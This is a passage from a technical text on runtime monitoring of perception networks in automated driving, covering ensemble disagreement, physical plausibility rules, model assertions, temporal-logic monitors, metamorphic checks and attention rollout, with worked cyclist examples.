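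Ensemble members can make the same errors because they share training data, labels and architecture. If the training data contained no cargo bikes, all the networks may measure the distance to the rider and ignore the long box in front. If timing errors in a lidar scan put the training labels for moving cyclists half a metre too far ahead, every network will learn to reproduce the shift. If the test labels have the same fault, neither the spread nor the measured error will reveal it. The architecture can also cause a shared error, for example if it shrinks the image so much that a distant cyclist disappears for all five networks.

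A team can try to make the ensemble members more different by varying the architecture or training data, but this doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested ensembles that combined image classifiers with different architectures. These ensembles were no more accurate on shifted images than one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images.

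### What spread adds to one network's confidence

The main experiment by Abe and colleagues asks whether disagreement provides a warning that a single network can't give. They measured a classifier's uncertainty as

U(p) = 1 − Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y)²

Like entropy, this measure splits exactly into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, which here is the variance of their probabilities. For the five cyclist probabilities in the previous section, the total is 0.48, made up of 0.256 average uncertainty and 0.224 variance.

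Abe and colleagues tested 13 ensembles on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as new photographs of the same classes or images with added blur. As expected, ensemble variance was higher on the shifted images. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for both sets, with differences that were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The overall variance rose because more of the shifted images made the individual networks uncertain, so ensemble spread gave little indication of unfamiliarity beyond that uncertainty.

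Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four classifiers with one larger network of similar accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. A larger network can therefore provide much of what an ensemble does. They still consider ensembles a dependable way to improve performance, since it is not always easy to train one network that matches an ensemble.

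These results have two limits when applied to the cyclist. The shifted images still showed classes that the networks had learned, so the results are weaker evidence about an object of a new kind. The experiment also compares familiar images with shifted ones, rather than correct answers with wrong ones. When two images have the same average confidence, the networks may be more likely to misclassify the one they disagree on. This is a good reason to test whether spread predicts error better than a single network's confidence does.

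### Why the spread shrinks in larger networks

A fixed alarm threshold can also fail when the team enlarges the network. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* starts from a simple case. Suppose each of five "members" is itself the average of ten networks. Averaging ten independent predictions divides their variance by ten, so a spread of 0.58 m² would fall to about 0.06 m². The networks have learned nothing new about the cyclist. The disagreement has moved inside the members, where a comparison of their averages can't detect it. In terms of mutual information,

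total disagreement = disagreement between members + average disagreement within members

The first term on the right goes to zero as the groups grow. When 24 image classifiers were divided into groups of different sizes, larger groups disagreed less with each other on unfamiliar images, and the AUROC for recognising these images from that disagreement slowly declined with group size.

The paper's hypothesis is that one wide network acts somewhat like such a group, because its layers average over many internal units. In experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks' predictions differed less from one another, while accuracy stayed about the same. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A related explanation from theory is that, under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks all arrive at the same function whatever their starting weights.

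However, the AUROC for telling the digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly with width, even though the spread shrank for both kinds of image. A smaller spread is therefore not necessarily a worse warning signal. A team that replaces its perception network with a larger one has to set the alarm threshold again and repeat the ranking tests, because the monitor could stop raising alarms at the old threshold even if the spread still ranks inputs well.

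### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

The formulas in the previous section always split total uncertainty into two numbers, but they don't guarantee that one measures only missing knowledge and the other only noise. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found that none separated the two in practice. They recommend choosing an estimator for each task, since the best one for recognising unfamiliar images may not be the best for measuring ambiguity.

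Abe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an experiment. If variance measured epistemic uncertainty, it should have been higher on the shifted images even when the individual networks were equally uncertain. Sicking and colleagues argue more generally that the training data for a realistic task cover the possible inputs so thinly that a clear distinction is difficult.

One reply is that these failures come from the approximation rather than the idea. Abe and colleagues themselves show that exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible model by how well it explains the data, gives higher variance on unfamiliar inputs after allowing for noise. An ensemble of five networks only roughly approximates this. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* defends mutual information as a measure of how much the uncertainty would fall if one knew the right model. This interpretation requires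 training to respond to new data approximately as Bayesian inference would.

The reply defends the concept, but the experiments are a strong reason to test the two numbers before trusting them. A team can do this by training one ensemble without cargo bikes and another with them. The spread for cargo bikes should fall, while the predicted noise should stay about the same. Blurring familiar images should mainly raise the predicted noise. The team needs to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty when choosing between collecting more data and buying a better camera. For an alarm, it needs only a score that predicts failure, whichever kind of uncertainty the score contains.

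### A test for the cyclist ensemble

The team should choose the shifts before it sees any results, because choosing afterwards would make it easy to report only those the ensemble detected. It could withhold all cargo bikes, all night recordings and one city from training, and keep them for the test. The team also needs ordinary encounters, some for setting the alarm threshold and interval width and others for the final test. None of the withheld shifts should influence these settings.

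The team should report a separate result for each shift. If the spread gives an AUROC of 0.9 at night and 0.55 for cargo bikes, an average would hide that it is barely useful for detecting the cargo-bike failures. The team should also report how many familiar cases raise an alarm, because a monitor that flags every night scene may separate day from night perfectly without indicating which cyclists the network misplaces.

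The baseline is the confidence of one network from the ensemble on the same cases. The team can use the entropy of that network's probability for the cyclist's existence and its predicted variance for distance. Also comparing the spread with the average confidence of all five networks separates the benefit of measuring disagreement from that of averaging. If one network's confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.79 and the spread reaches 0.80, the improvement hardly justifies running four extra networks as a monitor.

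Detecting a small difference in AUROC requires many failures. With 20 failures and 200 sound encounters, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06 by a common approximation. To compare two scores, the team can repeatedly draw a random sample of encounters, with replacement, and calculate the difference between the AUROCs each time. Here too, it should draw whole encounters, not single frames.

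The results should be separate for each interface. Kumar and colleagues' system contains a first network that predicts how the plasma current responds to currents in the surrounding conductors, and a second that uses this response to predict the growth rate. They report the spread for the growth rate, so a high value would not show which network was uncertain. For the car, a results sheet could use these definitions:

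| Output | Failure | Spread | Single-network baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the cyclist | Missing from the combined object list | Mutual information | Entropy of the probability |
| Distance to the cyclist | Error above 1.67 m | Variance of the five distances | Predicted variance |
| Forecast | Most likely option is wrong | Mutual information between the options | Entropy of the options |
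| Planned path | Too little clearance to the cyclist | Variance of the five paths | Predicted variance, if the planner provides one |

For each row, the team reports AUROC, the detection rate at an acceptable false alarm rate, and the error remaining after removing the most uncertain 10% and 20% of cases. For distances and paths, it also reports the coverage of the 90% intervals.

The test must include any cyclist whom all five networks miss. An evaluation script may silently drop such a case because there is no predicted object from which to calculate a spread. The team should count it as a failure with the lowest possible risk score, since the car would have received no warning.

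## Checking physical plausibility in space and time

An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members make. But if the mistake places a cyclist two metres above the road, a simple height check will detect it without labels or a second copy of the network. Some plausibility rules apply to a single output, while others compare outputs from different moments, elements or sensors.

### Rules for a single output

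In the table, *l* is an object's length, *V* its volume, *z* the height of its lowest point and *g* the height of the road at that place. The limits are examples, and a team should replace them with values measured on real objects.

| Rule | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible size | l<sub>min</sub> ≤ l ≤ l<sub>max</sub> | A bicycle is between 1.2 and 2.6 m long |
| No overlapping solid objects | V(A ∩ B) ≤ ε min(V(A), V(B)) | Two objects share at most 10% of the smaller one's volume |
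| On the ground | −h ≤ z − g ≤ h | The wheels are within 0.3 m of the road surface |

The overlap rule is meant for boxes in three dimensions. In a camera image, the box around a cyclist normally overlaps the box around a car parked behind, so the rule would raise frequent false alarms. Heavy overlap in an image can still indicate a duplicate detection. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) lists a detector's outputs for six successive KITTI images. In the first, a box labelled "pedestrian" lies entirely inside one labelled "cyclist", so the detector had probably reported the same person twice.

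### Rules across time

Here *p* is an object's position, *v* its speed or velocity, *ω* its rate of turn, Δ*t* the time between frames and *k* the number of frames between the two outputs.

| Rule | Test | Example for a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | ‖p<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>t−k</sub>‖/(kΔt) ≤ v<sub>max</sub> | At most 15 m/s |
| Acceleration | ‖v<sub>t</sub> − v<sub>t−k</sub>‖/(kΔt) ≤ a<sub>max</sub> | At most 8 m/s² |
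| Turning | vω ≤ a<sub>side</sub> | With a sideways limit of 5 m/s², at most 57° per second when riding at 5 m/s |
| Stable class | class<sub>t</sub> = class<sub>t−1</sub> | A cyclist does not become a pedestrian |
| No vanishing | If an object is missing at t, something hides it or it has left the field of view | A cyclist does not disappear from an open road |

The positions must be in a fixed coordinate frame. From a car travelling at 10 m/s, every parked vehicle appears to move at 10 m/s. Errors in the car's position and heading also make surrounding objects appear to move, so alarms for every object at once suggest an error in the car's positioning system.

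An occupancy grid has no object identities, but a similar rule applies to its cells. Solid matter in a cell must have come from somewhere nearby or from a place the sensors could not see:

occupied<sub>t</sub>(c) → there is a cell c′ with ‖c − c′‖ ≤ v<sub>max</sub>Δt that was occupied or hidden at t − 1

With ten grids a second and a speed limit of 15 m/s, the search radius is 1.5 m. But a plain grid doesn't record whether a cell belongs to a cyclist or a fast car. Raising the limit to 40 m/s to allow for fast cars increases the radius to 4.0 m, and on a busy street most false objects would have an occupied cell within that distance.

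A team can apply the same tests to a *world model*, a network that predicts how a whole scene will develop. If a predicted car disappears from an open road eight steps into the future, the prediction is wrong whatever the real car later does. A predicted collision, however, is physically possible and may be information the planner needs.

### Rules between elements and between sensors

A forecast should begin where the tracked object is now. If its first point lies Δ*t* after the latest tracked position *p*, the test is

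‖ŷ<sub>1</sub> − (p + vΔt)‖ ≤ ε

For the cyclist at 20.0 m riding at 5.0 m/s, a forecast point 0.1 s later should be close to 20.5 m. A point at 24 m could mean that the two elements measure from different parts of the car, that one of them used an old message, or that the forecast belongs to another cyclist. Testing each network in isolation would miss these ordinary software faults. A second rule should require a forecast for every tracked object near the car, since a missing forecast has no starting point to check.

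Two sensors that see the same area should report the same objects. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote a short function that looks for lidar boxes without a matching camera box. A version that works in both directions looks like this:

```
disagreements = 0
for each lidar box:
    project it onto the camera image
    if it overlaps no camera box: add 1
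for each camera box within lidar range:
    if it overlaps no projected lidar box: add 1
```

The example function in Kang and colleagues' paper contains only the first loop, so it would not flag a cyclist that only the camera had detected.

An output can also be compared with the raw measurements. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) check the heading of a vehicle that a network has detected by radar. A heading error of 5° matters to the next element because, for a car travelling at 10 m/s, it shifts the predicted position sideways by 0.87 m after one second.

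Their method turns the predicted box in steps of 1°, from −10° to +10°. For each angle, a physical model calculates where along the four sides the radar should receive reflections, how many and how strong. It takes into account which sides face the sensor and how the spinning wheels spread the measured speeds. The method then compares these three expected patterns with the measured ones using the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. It rescales each distance to run from 0 to 1 over the 21 angles and adds them:

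S(θ) = W<sub>position</sub>(θ) + W<sub>count</sub>(θ) + W<sub>strength</sub>(θ)

The angle with the lowest score becomes the correction. In 1,192 test frames, the share with a heading error of at least 5° fell from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the average error fell from 3.50° to 2.84°. All the frames show one car in an indoor hall, within 25 m of a stationary sensor, so the result may not carry over to traffic.

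The method can also make a good estimate worse. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true headings from the recordings they had used to set it up, it still turned the box by 3.35° on average. The score is also less suited to raising an alarm because, after rescaling, one of the 21 angles can score well even if none fits the measurements well. A team that wanted an alarm could keep the original distances or flag frames with unusually large corrections.

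### Conservation laws inside a simulation

Inside a physical simulation, conservation laws provide strict rules. For a section of pipe containing a mass *M* of fluid, the imbalance relative to the inflow is

r = (dM/dt − inflow + outflow)/inflow

If 100 kg of molten salt enters and 97 kg leaves each second while the amount inside stays constant, 3% of the inflow is missing and *r* is −0.03. Energy and momentum have similar balances, with extra terms for heat sources and forces. Even a correct simulation leaves a small imbalance from rounding and its finite grid and time steps, so the team should measure the normal imbalance on trusted runs before setting a limit.

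The check is most useful when a network outputs the flow or temperature itself. It is much less informative for the eddy-viscosity network in the reactor example, because the solver enforces the mass balance regardless of the viscosity it receives. There, the team can instead require the turbulence energy *k* and timescale *τ* to be non-negative, because a negative eddy viscosity would amplify velocity differences instead of smoothing them, which can make the simulation unstable. The viscosity should also stay the same when the team rotates the coordinate axes, since the choice of axes has no physical effect. If the builders designed the network to have this property, a failure points to a programming error.

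### How position noise causes false alarms

Rules about motion can fail because of small errors that would not matter to the planner. Suppose the errors in the cyclist's reported position have a standard deviation of 0.3 m along the direction of travel and are independent from frame to frame. The perception network reports ten positions a second. A speed calculated from two successive positions contains both errors, so its standard deviation is

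σ<sub>v</sub> = √2 × 0.3/0.1 = 4.2 m/s

The cyclist is riding at 5 m/s and the limit is 15 m/s. A false alarm occurs when the speed error exceeds 10 m/s, or 2.36 standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, this happens in about 0.9% of frames, or once every 11 seconds. With 20 cyclists in view, there would be a false alarm about every half second.

Comparing positions that are farther apart in time reduces the speed error, but it also allows larger jumps to pass:

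| Time between the two positions | Standard deviation of the speed | False alarms for one cyclist | Smallest forward jump above the limit, ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.2 m/s | One every 11 seconds | 1.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.1 m/s | About one a day | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.85 m/s | Practically none | 5.0 m |

The last column follows from the distance a cyclist could cover at the limit. In 0.5 s, this is 7.5 m. The real cyclist covers 2.5 m in that time, so a jump of up to 5.0 m would go undetected.

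The longer interval also causes delay. If the reported position starts to run away at 20 m/s, the 0.5 s average exceeds the limit only after a third of a second, during which the car travels 3.3 m. For a newly detected cyclist, the check cannot start until the track is half a second old. In this example, 0.2 s is a much better compromise than either other interval.

Another common remedy is to raise an alarm only after two violations in a row. This removes most alarms caused by noise, but it can also remove alarms the team wants. The rule would catch a reported position that jumps away and straight back, because both jumps break the speed limit. If the position instead jumps by 3 m and then stays on its new course, only one pair of successive frames breaks the limit, so the rule would miss the error even though the position remains wrong.

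Acceleration is even more sensitive to noise because it depends on three positions. When it is calculated from successive frames, its standard deviation is √6 × 0.3/0.1² = 73 m/s², roughly ten times the limit in the earlier table. With positions one second apart, the standard deviation falls to 0.73 m/s², but the calculation then needs two seconds of tracking.

These figures assume that position errors are independent between frames. If the network places the cyclist 0.3 m too far ahead in every frame, the error cancels and the calculated speed is correct. Real position errors are often partly shared between frames, so the actual rate of false alarms may be lower. The team can measure this rate by running the rule on recordings in which the network's positions are known to be good enough.

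### Writing rules as model assertions

Kang and colleagues use the term *model assertion* for a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score. A score of zero means the function found no violation, and a higher score might count the objects that broke the rule. Engineers can write these functions in an ordinary programming language. Each of the six that Kang and colleagues tested took at most 60 lines of code, including shared calculations such as the overlap of two boxes.

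For consistency rules, the engineer only needs to supply three things: how to identify an object, which of its properties should stay the same, and a minimum time *T* between changes. The software then generates the checks. If *T* is one second, a cyclist may appear, but a check fails if the cyclist appears, disappears and reappears within a second. The software can also propose a correction, such as the class that the object had in most frames. For a missing box, the engineer supplies a function that estimates it, for instance by averaging the positions before and after the gap.

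Kang and colleagues tested the rules on the outputs of object detectors, which would be internal outputs in a complete car. For each rule, they drew 50 alarms at random and checked whether each one corresponded to a real error in the detector's output.

| Rule | Data | Alarms with a real detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Object disappears and returns | Street video at night | 96% |
| Object appears only briefly | Street video at night | 88% |
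| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | Street video at night | 100% |
| Camera and lidar disagree | nuScenes | 98% |

For the first two rules, the remaining alarms came from mistakes in linking boxes between frames. These alarms would still be useful if the next element received the tracks. With 50 alarms per rule, a perfect score is compatible with a true share of about 94%. The experiment also doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that raised no alarm.

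An uncertainty check would probably have missed some of the errors. In the street video, they included boxes with higher confidence than 94% of all boxes. The rules depend on the frame rate, however. Kang and colleagues did not use the disappearance rule on nuScenes because two labelled frames a second were too few.

### Translating a rule into temporal logic

A programmed function can contain any calculation, so it is flexible but hard to compare with a written requirement. *Temporal logic* provides a fixed notation for statements about time, and a general program can check any statement written in it. *Timed quality temporal logic* (TQTL) was designed for perception. Its formulas can refer to each object's identity, class and confidence, and to the time since an earlier frame. *Spatio-temporal perception logic* (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced, adds areas, distances and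 overlaps.

Take the rule "If a confidently detected object vanishes away from the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it." In a slightly simplified form of their notation, this becomes

□ ∀a. ((P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a) ∧ ○ ∀b. b ≠ a) → ∃c. (c ≠ a ∧ overlap(a, c)))

The formula reads from left to right:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ ∀a | In every frame and for every object *a* |
| P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a) | If its confidence is above 0.8 and it is away from the edge |
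| ○ ∀b. b ≠ a | And no object in the next frame has its identity |
| → ∃c. c ≠ a ∧ overlap(a, c) | Then some other object *c* has a box that overlaps that of *a* |

A car parked behind the cyclist would also satisfy the formula, because its box overlaps the cyclist's, even though it can't explain the disappearance. On a crowded street, where most boxes overlap something, the formula would rarely raise an alarm. If the system knows the distances, the team should add the condition that *c* is closer to the camera than *a*.

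The formula also relies on the tracker to give each object a lasting identity. In the six KITTI images, object 2 changes from cyclist to pedestrian in the third image and back in the fourth, while its box hardly moves, so the class label really changed for the same object. In the fifth image, object 2 is a pedestrian again, but its box matches that of object 3 in the previous image, so the tracker has mixed up the identities. A stable-class rule flags both events, and an engineer has to look at the boxes to see whether classification or tracking failed.

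Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can take impractically long, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted set of formulas for which checking time grows only polynomially. Their program works on complete recordings. With a fuller version of the disappearance rule, it also found inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 of KITTI's 21 tracking sequences.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that runs while the system is operating. It keeps only as many past frames as the formula needs. If the formula refers to future frames, the monitor waits for them, so it evaluates the disappearance rule above one frame late. The paper tests the monitor on internal outputs by connecting it to an object detector and a tracker in the CARLA simulator.

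One of their two rules requires each object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. At ten frames a second, a 1.8 m bicycle crossing in front of the camera at 5 m/s moves 0.5 m between frames, so about 72% of its box still overlaps. At two frames a second, it moves 2.5 m and the boxes no longer overlap, so even a perfectly tracked cyclist would break the rule every time.

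The other rule requires that any object detected away from the image edge with a confidence above 0.8 was also detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. This would also flag a real cyclist who emerges from behind a van, unless the team adds an exception. With ten objects in view, each rule took around 0.6 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for a car. Balakrishnan and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates.

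These logics need objects with positions and classes, which a latent interface does not provide. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the basic conditions in terms of learned features and combines them with temporal operators. In several robot manipulation tasks, the monitor's verdicts closely matched what actually happened. This approach avoids the extra computation and errors of a separate readout, but a condition on learned features is harder for people to review than a speed limit in metres per second.

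### When there is no fixed limit

No physical constant determines whether a cyclist's path around a parked van is reasonable. A team can instead train a model on real outputs and use it to score new ones. If *p*(*y* | *s*) is the model's probability density for an output *y* in scene *s*, the score is

s<sub>plaus</sub> = −log p(y | s)

A high score means that similar outputs were rare in the training data. A cyclist riding against the traffic would therefore look implausible if the training data contained few such cyclists. The learned model's training data can also have the same gaps as that of the network it is meant to check.

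In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, Keser (2023) proposes using concept bottleneck models to give reasons for the results of plausibility checks. The nameable properties in these models could serve as the reasons. For example, a checker might support the label "cyclist" by reporting two wheels and a rider. Keser presents a research plan without results and notes that these models depend on suitable concepts and may lose important detail.

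General knowledge can also supply reasons for a plausibility judgement. Gilpin's *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* describes a monitor that combines a perception label with facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. For an adult pedestrian in nuScenes, the monitor judged a box 0.62 m by 0.67 m and 1.64 m high reasonable and gave the person's size and usual location as reasons. One of its logical rules accepts a movement if the moving object is animate and near the place in question. Gilpin gives no detection or false alarm rates.

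*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) compares learned judgement with fixed rules for checking Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia. The model outputs a short explanation, such as "nudge left", and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The check is whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, so it compares two final outputs of the same model. People judged that 26 of 100 paths did not match the accompanying explanations.

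The fixed-rule monitor translates the explanation and the path into separate lists of standard manoeuvres and compares the lists. The other monitors use a language model to judge whether the explanation matches the path.

| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the path's coordinates | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with positions relative to the lane as well | 21 | 4 |
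| Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with the same lane information | 23 | 16 |

Much of the improvement came from a better description of the motion. In one scene, the explanation was "nudge left", but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car had moved from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, which matched the explanation. Fixed rules about turning or changing lanes face the same problem and should also use positions measured relative to the lane.

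Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matching ones (seven of 26, compared with two of 74). The best monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths but also raised 18 alarms on the 91 safe paths. Yu and colleagues had first removed 50 of 150 cases because the explanation was unreliable, for instance when it mentioned a vehicle that was not in the lane. A monitor in a moving car would also receive such explanations, and a path that matched one could pass the check.

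### Checking how outputs change with inputs

A *metamorphic relation* states how an output should change when the input changes in a known way. Neither output has to be correct for the comparison to reveal a problem. If the team mirrors a camera image, a cyclist 2.0 m to the right should appear 2.0 m to the left. With *M* for mirroring and *p*(*I*) for the position reported for image *I*, the violation is

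u = ‖M p(I) − p(M I)‖

If the network instead places the mirrored cyclist 1.2 m to the left, *u* is 0.8 m, so at least one of the two positions must be wrong by 0.4 m or more. The error may be only in the mirrored case. If the network places both cyclists 3 m too far away, *u* is zero.

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses such relations to monitor networks that steer directly from camera images. Four of its five relations require the steering angle to stay nearly the same when the image is darkened, blurred, changed in contrast or given random noise. The fifth requires the angle to change sign when the image is mirrored. Checking each relation takes one extra run of the network. To avoid alarms from single frames, the monitor combines the scores of ten images, giving more weight to recent ones. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the highest value from a set of normal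 drives by more than 10%.

The tests used a small rover that followed coloured tape on two indoor circuits, and a simulated car controlled by DAVE-2. The figures below are the shares of cases in which the mirroring relation and an ensemble of ten networks each raised an alarm. Where two values are given, they are for the rover's two circuits.

| Test | Mirroring | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Rover, altered camera images | 35% and 65% | 31% and 37% |
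| Rover, altered surroundings | 44% and 56% | 11% and 11% |
| Rover, faulty network | 100% and 100% | 53% and 33% |
| Rover, normal driving (false alarms) | 0% and 10% | 7% and 3% |
| Simulated car, bad weather or changing light | 54% | 26% |
| Simulated car, faulty network | 43% | 22% |
| Simulated car, normal driving (false alarms) | 20% | 0% |

In every row except those for normal driving, the vehicle eventually left its lane. The perfect result for faulty rover networks is partly due to their longer drives. A single alarm at any point counted as a detection, and these drives lasted about 20 to 40 seconds before the failure, compared with about five to seven seconds for those with altered images or surroundings.

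The false alarm rates rose when conditions were abnormal but the rover stayed on course. Mirroring raised an alarm in 8% to 50% of such drives with altered images and in 23% and 53% of those with mildly faulty networks. An alarm about a faulty network that still drives acceptably is useful in a workshop test but could cause needless stops in a moving car.

No single relation was best everywhere. For faulty networks in the simulated car, changing the contrast detected 88% of failures and mirroring only 43%, but for the rover, mirroring detected more. The team therefore has to select relations for its own network. Mirroring is less natural on real roads than on a taped circuit, because it reverses the writing on signs and puts traffic on the other side. The same relations can be used on an object list, but the detection rates do not apply there, because Ayerdi and colleagues tested only the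 final steering output.

### Where plausibility checks fail

A wrong output can satisfy every rule. If the perception network reports a pedestrian-sized litter bin as a pedestrian standing still, the size, speed and position are all possible. Keser also points out that a checker activated by a network's output can find false detections but not missed objects. The disappearance rule helps only if the network detected the cyclist at least once. Otherwise, the team needs to compare the network's output with another sensor's.

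A correct output can also break a rule. A bicycle on a car's roof rack may travel at 30 m/s, two metres above the road. Gilpin gives the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights, which normally stay in one place. Keeping an object that breaks a rule and marking it as doubtful is safer than deleting it, because deletion could remove a real cyclist from the planner's input after a fall or collision, when the cyclist's motion is most unusual.

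Smoothing can prevent the rules from catching an error. Suppose a tracker predicts the cyclist's next position and then moves its estimate 20% of the way towards each new detection. If the detections suddenly shift 4.0 m forward, the raw positions imply a speed of 45 m/s, far above the limit. The tracker's estimate moves only 1.3 m, 0.5 m from normal riding and 0.8 m from the correction, which implies 13 m/s and passes the check. After five frames, the estimate is off by 2.7 m without having triggered an alarm. The team should therefore also check the detections before smoothing, or monitor the gap between each detection and the tracker's prediction.

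Training on the rules has a similar effect. Kang and colleagues used their automatic corrections as training labels, which raised the detector's mean average precision on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9. But a network can also satisfy the disappearance rule without improving, by never reporting a faint cyclist or by continuing to report one who has turned off the road. Once a rule has influenced training, fewer alarms are no longer good evidence of fewer errors. The team should keep some rules out of training and compare the new network with ground truth again.

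## Visualising attention and testing what it shows

If a planned path passes too close to the cyclist, engineers will want to know which inputs led the planner to choose it. When the planner is a transformer, its attention weights may show this. They require no labels or extra networks, and they give the exact weight of each input in one step of the computation. But the path also depends on many other steps, so the team has to test whether the weights indicate which inputs influenced it.

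### How attention works and where it sits

A transformer represents each input, such as an object or a patch of an image, by a vector called a *token*. It multiplies tokens by learned matrices to get three kinds of vector: queries, keys and values. With these as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* numbers in each key, the output is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>⊤</sup>/√d)V

The product of a query and a key is a score for how well they match. The softmax function turns the scores *s* for one query into positive weights that add up to one:

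a<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup>/Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>

Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would push nearly all the weight onto one input. Suppose *d* is 4 and the planner's query has a dot product of 4 with the cyclist's key and 0 with a parked van's. The scores are then 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 times the cyclist's value vector plus 0.12 times the van's. Each layer runs several of these computations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

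A driving network can use attention in at least three places:

| Place | Queries come from | Keys and values come from | What a map can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images to top-down map | Cells of a grid around the car | Image features | Which image regions the cyclist's cell weights most |
| Among objects | Each object | All objects | Which other road users the cyclist's forecast weights most |
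| Objects to planner | The planner | Objects and route | How much weight the planner gives the cyclist |

The first kind of map can help find a calibration fault, for example if the cell 20 m ahead puts most of its weight on a patch of sky. Some designs save computation by letting each cell read only a few points in the images, so the rest of the map is blank even where the image contains something important.

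### From raw weights to rollout

The simplest map shows the raw weights of one head in one layer. A network with six layers and eight heads per layer has 48 such maps for each query, so it is easy to pick one that fits an explanation one already favours. Averaging the heads avoids this choice but can hide a specialised head. If one head gives the cyclist a weight of 0.8 and the other seven give it zero, the average is 0.1.

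Raw weights in later layers have another problem, because the tokens there already contain information from one another. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout* to trace the weights back to the original inputs. Each layer also adds a token's old content to its new content, through what is called a residual connection. Rollout approximates this by averaging the layer's attention matrix *W* with the identity matrix *I*, and then multiplies the layers:

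A<sub>l</sub> = ½(W<sub>l</sub> + I)

R = A<sub>L</sub> … A<sub>2</sub>A<sub>1</sub>

Take two tokens, the planner's and the cyclist's, and two layers. Each row gives one token's weights on both.

| | Attention | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] | [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] |
| Layer 2 | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]] | [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]] |

The planner's rollout weights are

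on itself: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725

on the cyclist: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275

The last layer alone shows 0.5 for each. Rollout gives the cyclist less because the planner's token keeps much of its own content and the cyclist's token already contained some of the planner's content.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and measured the change in the prediction. In the last layer, this change had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with raw attention weights. In the first layer, where little mixing had taken place, the correlation for raw weights was 0.69.

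The advantage did not carry over well to another network. Rollout's correlation with gradients, which indicate how strongly a small change in each input would affect the output, was 0.54 in the verb network. In DistilBERT, a language model trained to judge the sentiment of sentences, the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights.

Rollout leaves out most of what a transformer computes. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the ordinary neural layers between the attention layers. They also study what repeated multiplication does to the map. The largest difference between two tokens' rollout weights is

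κ(R) = ½ max<sub>i,k</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>ij</sub> − R<sub>kj</sub>|

In the example, the cyclist's rollout weights are 0.235 and 0.765, so κ is 0.49. This is the product of the κ values for the two averaged layers, 0.7 × 0.7. With twelve such layers, κ would be 0.014, and rollout would give every token almost the same map. Biccari and colleagues warn that this similarity is not evidence of learning, because an untrained network can show it too. In their networks, which estimate age from measurements of a person's metabolism, the rows became more alike with depth. The rollout ranking of the inputs also agreed only weakly with a gradient-based ranking, apart from some inputs near the top.

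### Weighting attention by its effect

Rollout gives the same map whichever output the engineers want to explain. A planner's map would be identical for "why did the car brake?" and "why did it move left?". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, therefore start from one chosen output and work backwards. Their method first distributes the output's value over the units of the layer before it, then over those of the layer before that, keeping the total constant. This gives each attention weight a relevance *R*. The method multiplies *R* by the gradient ∇*A*, which measures how the chosen output would change if that weight increased slightly. For each layer, the result is

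Ā = I + mean<sub>heads</sub>((∇A ⊙ R)<sup>+</sup>)

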